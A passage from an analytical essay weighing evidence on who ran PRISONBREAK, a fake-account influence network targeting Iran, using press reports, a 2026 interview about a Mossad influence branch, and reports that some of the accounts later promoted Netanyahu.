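Several outlets merged the findings of the two investigations. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* describes the roughly fifty accounts that Citizen Lab catalogued, then attributes them to a private contractor and says they boosted Gamliel's posts. OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Promotes Reza Pahlavi on Social Media* (2025), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, describes both sets of findings as one Israeli-funded campaign for Pahlavi. International Business Times UK calls the campaigns "separate but linked", but attributes the fake woman's Telegram group to the wrong campaign.

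The combined version wrongly suggests that PRISONBREAK has witnesses and a known source of funding. A reader would reasonably conclude that insiders had confirmed Israel's role and that only the contractor's name was missing.

Even if the Pahlavi campaign was separate from PRISONBREAK, it makes it more likely that Israel ran PRISONBREAK. Citizen Lab's comparison of suspects left out how often each of them runs fake accounts in Persian, and the Pahlavi investigation provides some evidence of this for Israel. For example, someone considering only Israel and the United States might start with a 75% chance that Israel ran PRISONBREAK, or odds of 3 to 1. If journalists had a 60% chance of uncovering a campaign like the Pahlavi one with Israel behind PRISONBREAK, and a 40% chance with the United States behind it, the discovery would raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. These figures are illustrative,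 but the increase should be modest because Israel could have supported the Pahlavi campaign whoever ran PRISONBREAK.

The investigation more clearly favours a contractor over an agency. It shows that private suppliers in Israel had Persian-speaking staff, fake accounts and AI tools, and that public money was funding this kind of work. But people who work for a contractor are probably more willing to talk to reporters than intelligence officers are, so journalists would discover private campaigns more often even if agencies ran just as many.

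The funding arrangement also fits poorly with Citizen Lab's description of a contractor under "close supervision". A government-supported body may choose its own messages and suppliers, and officials would have no obvious reason to tell it which prison the air force was about to bomb. If PRISONBREAK had the same kind of sponsor, the Israeli state could have paid for it indirectly without directing it.

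### The Mossad's influence branch

In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom published an interview with "O.", the founder of a Mossad branch for influence operations (Ilnai, 2026). The article, *Secret Mossad branch revealed*, is evidence of what the Mossad could do and wanted to do, but it does not mention PRISONBREAK, Citizen Lab or Evin Prison, and it contains no claim of responsibility for this network.

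David Barnea, then head of the Mossad, created the branch in 2021. Until then the agency had only a smaller division for psychological warfare, which mostly targeted individuals. O. began by meeting advertisers, journalists and political campaigners, then set up a department to study the mood of the Iranian public, partly through opinion polls inside the country. The branch's mandate covered only Iran and Lebanon.

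One of its early operations targeted Rostam Ghasemi, an Iranian minister. In November 2022 the exile broadcaster Iran International published a photograph of him embracing a woman who was not his wife and was not wearing a hijab. The photograph led him to resign within days. Ilnai reports that the Mossad had held the photograph since 2011 and leaked it during the hijab protests.

Two of the branch's later methods resemble PRISONBREAK's. The Mossad runs fictitious social media accounts, which Ilnai calls a "poison machine", to spread information meant to destabilise the Iranian government. It also created online influencers with AI. But Ilnai describes the poison machine as part of the preparation for Israel's 2026 campaign against Iran and dates the influencers to the months after the June 2025 war, whereas PRISONBREAK had been active since January 2025. The Mossad may have started its fake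 accounts that early, but Ilnai doesn't say when they began.

The branch was certainly addressing Iranians in June 2025. On the first day of the war, blurred photographs of Mossad agents on Iranian soil reached the media. Israeli commentators saw them as self-promotion, but O. says the branch released them to make Iranians less afraid of their government, by showing that the regime was neither all-knowing nor immune. PRISONBREAK's posts that day showed scenes of disorder in Tehran and carried a similar message.

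Other parts of the interview fit less well. Ilnai writes that regime change was not a Mossad objective in the June 2025 war and became one only in the following months. PRISONBREAK's accounts had been calling for the fall of the Iranian government since the start of 2025. A different Israeli body may have run the accounts, or O.'s branch may have pursued regime change before it became official policy. O. recalls that colleagues were once forbidden to say "regime change", and describes having to run an influence operation inside the Mossad to persuade them that it was possible.

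O. also has a reputation to defend. Critics had attacked the Mossad because the Iranian government survived the 2026 war, and O. argues that the branch's work will still help bring that government down. As a former chief, O. has reason to exaggerate the branch's skill and to present its aims as favourably as possible. The existence of the branch and its fake accounts is easier to believe than O.'s estimate of their effect.

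The interview is stronger evidence than the Pahlavi campaign that Israel, rather than the United States, was behind PRISONBREAK. O. describes telling the Americans, before the 2026 war, that the Mossad could reach the Iranian public, amplify military strikes and call for an uprising. PRISONBREAK's operators tried something similar at Evin. O.'s account also suggests that Israel had this capability itself and was offering it to the United States. The CIA knew of the Mossad's plan and supported it, which makes American involvement in later operations plausible but does not show that the CIA took part in anything during 2025.

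The interview favours an agency over a contractor. Before it appeared, the best evidence of Israelis running fake Persian accounts came from a private project, so a contractor was the natural guess. The accounts the Mossad ran itself are an equally good model for an in-house operation. Both an agency and a contractor could have been involved, though, since an agency that consulted marketing professionals could also have hired some, and Ilnai does not say who did the daily work.

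The interview also makes the shared hashtags harder to interpret. A source told Ilnai that the Mossad had been trying to influence young people and supporters of Pahlavi. Posts praising Pahlavi could therefore come from an intelligence agency, a private body or real monarchists.

### Accounts that later promoted Netanyahu

On 22 October 2026, shortly before Israel's election, Haaretz reported that fake accounts from the earlier campaigns against the Iranian regime were supporting Netanyahu. PNN's *حسابات مرتبطة بحملة ضد النظام الإيراني تروّج لنتنياهو* (2026), a summary by a Palestinian news agency, traces the accounts to the two networks that Haaretz and TheMarker had covered a year earlier. PNN does not use the name PRISONBREAK, but the second network is almost certainly PRISONBREAK, given PNN's description of its Evin posts and fabricated video.

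The accounts reposted Netanyahu's campaign videos and attacked rivals such as Gadi Eisenkot. About 1,600 accounts had promoted Pahlavi in 2025, and 185 of them (12%) had interacted with Netanyahu's accounts since the election period opened on 27 July. PNN gives no separate figure for the Evin accounts, so it is unclear how many of them took part. Any that did were still online a year after Citizen Lab gave X their names. PNN's summary also has a heading about an Israeli denial, which apparently concerns the election accounts, not Evin.

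If a substantial share of PRISONBREAK's accounts campaigned for Netanyahu, the network's operator is much less likely to be American. The United States might want a revolt in Tehran, but it would have little reason to use the same accounts against Eisenkot. The same is true of most other governments.

An Israeli intelligence agency would also become less likely, because its officers would be interfering in their own country's election with accounts that Citizen Lab had already exposed, and discovery could end their careers. A contractor could more easily have reused old accounts for a new client, or sold them once they were no longer useful against Iran. This would shift the odds towards a contractor, the opposite of the Mossad interview's effect.

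The main alternative explanation is that the accounts belong to real opponents of the Iranian government. Netanyahu had twice gone to war with Iran, and many of Pahlavi's supporters admire him for that. Some exiles might well repost Netanyahu's election videos without being paid. The 12% figure for the pro-Pahlavi accounts is hard to judge without knowing how many genuine monarchists also reposted them.

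Paid promotion could also explain part of the pattern. About 5,000 accounts interacted with an AI-generated video of Netanyahu as a doctor treating three Israeli journalists for their "obsession". Only a third of the accounts were in Israel, and a third of the others seemed to belong to users from Iran, although the video was in Hebrew and was about an Israeli domestic dispute. As with the reposts of @TelAviv_Tehran, the overlap may come only from a shared supplier.

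Haaretz returned to the subject in November. *هاآرتص*, from RFE/RL's Persian service, Radio Farda, reports that the newspaper found a network of fake Iranian accounts encouraging Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day. This finding would affect the attribution only if the network included PRISONBREAK's accounts.

Anyone could easily check this by looking up the 53 accounts on Citizen Lab's published list, seeing which were still online in the autumn of 2026, and counting how many promoted Netanyahu. The same count for a group of genuine Pahlavi supporters would show whether the result was unusual. If most of the 53 had begun promoting Netanyahu in the same week, that would be hard to explain unless their operator or its client had an interest in Israeli politics.
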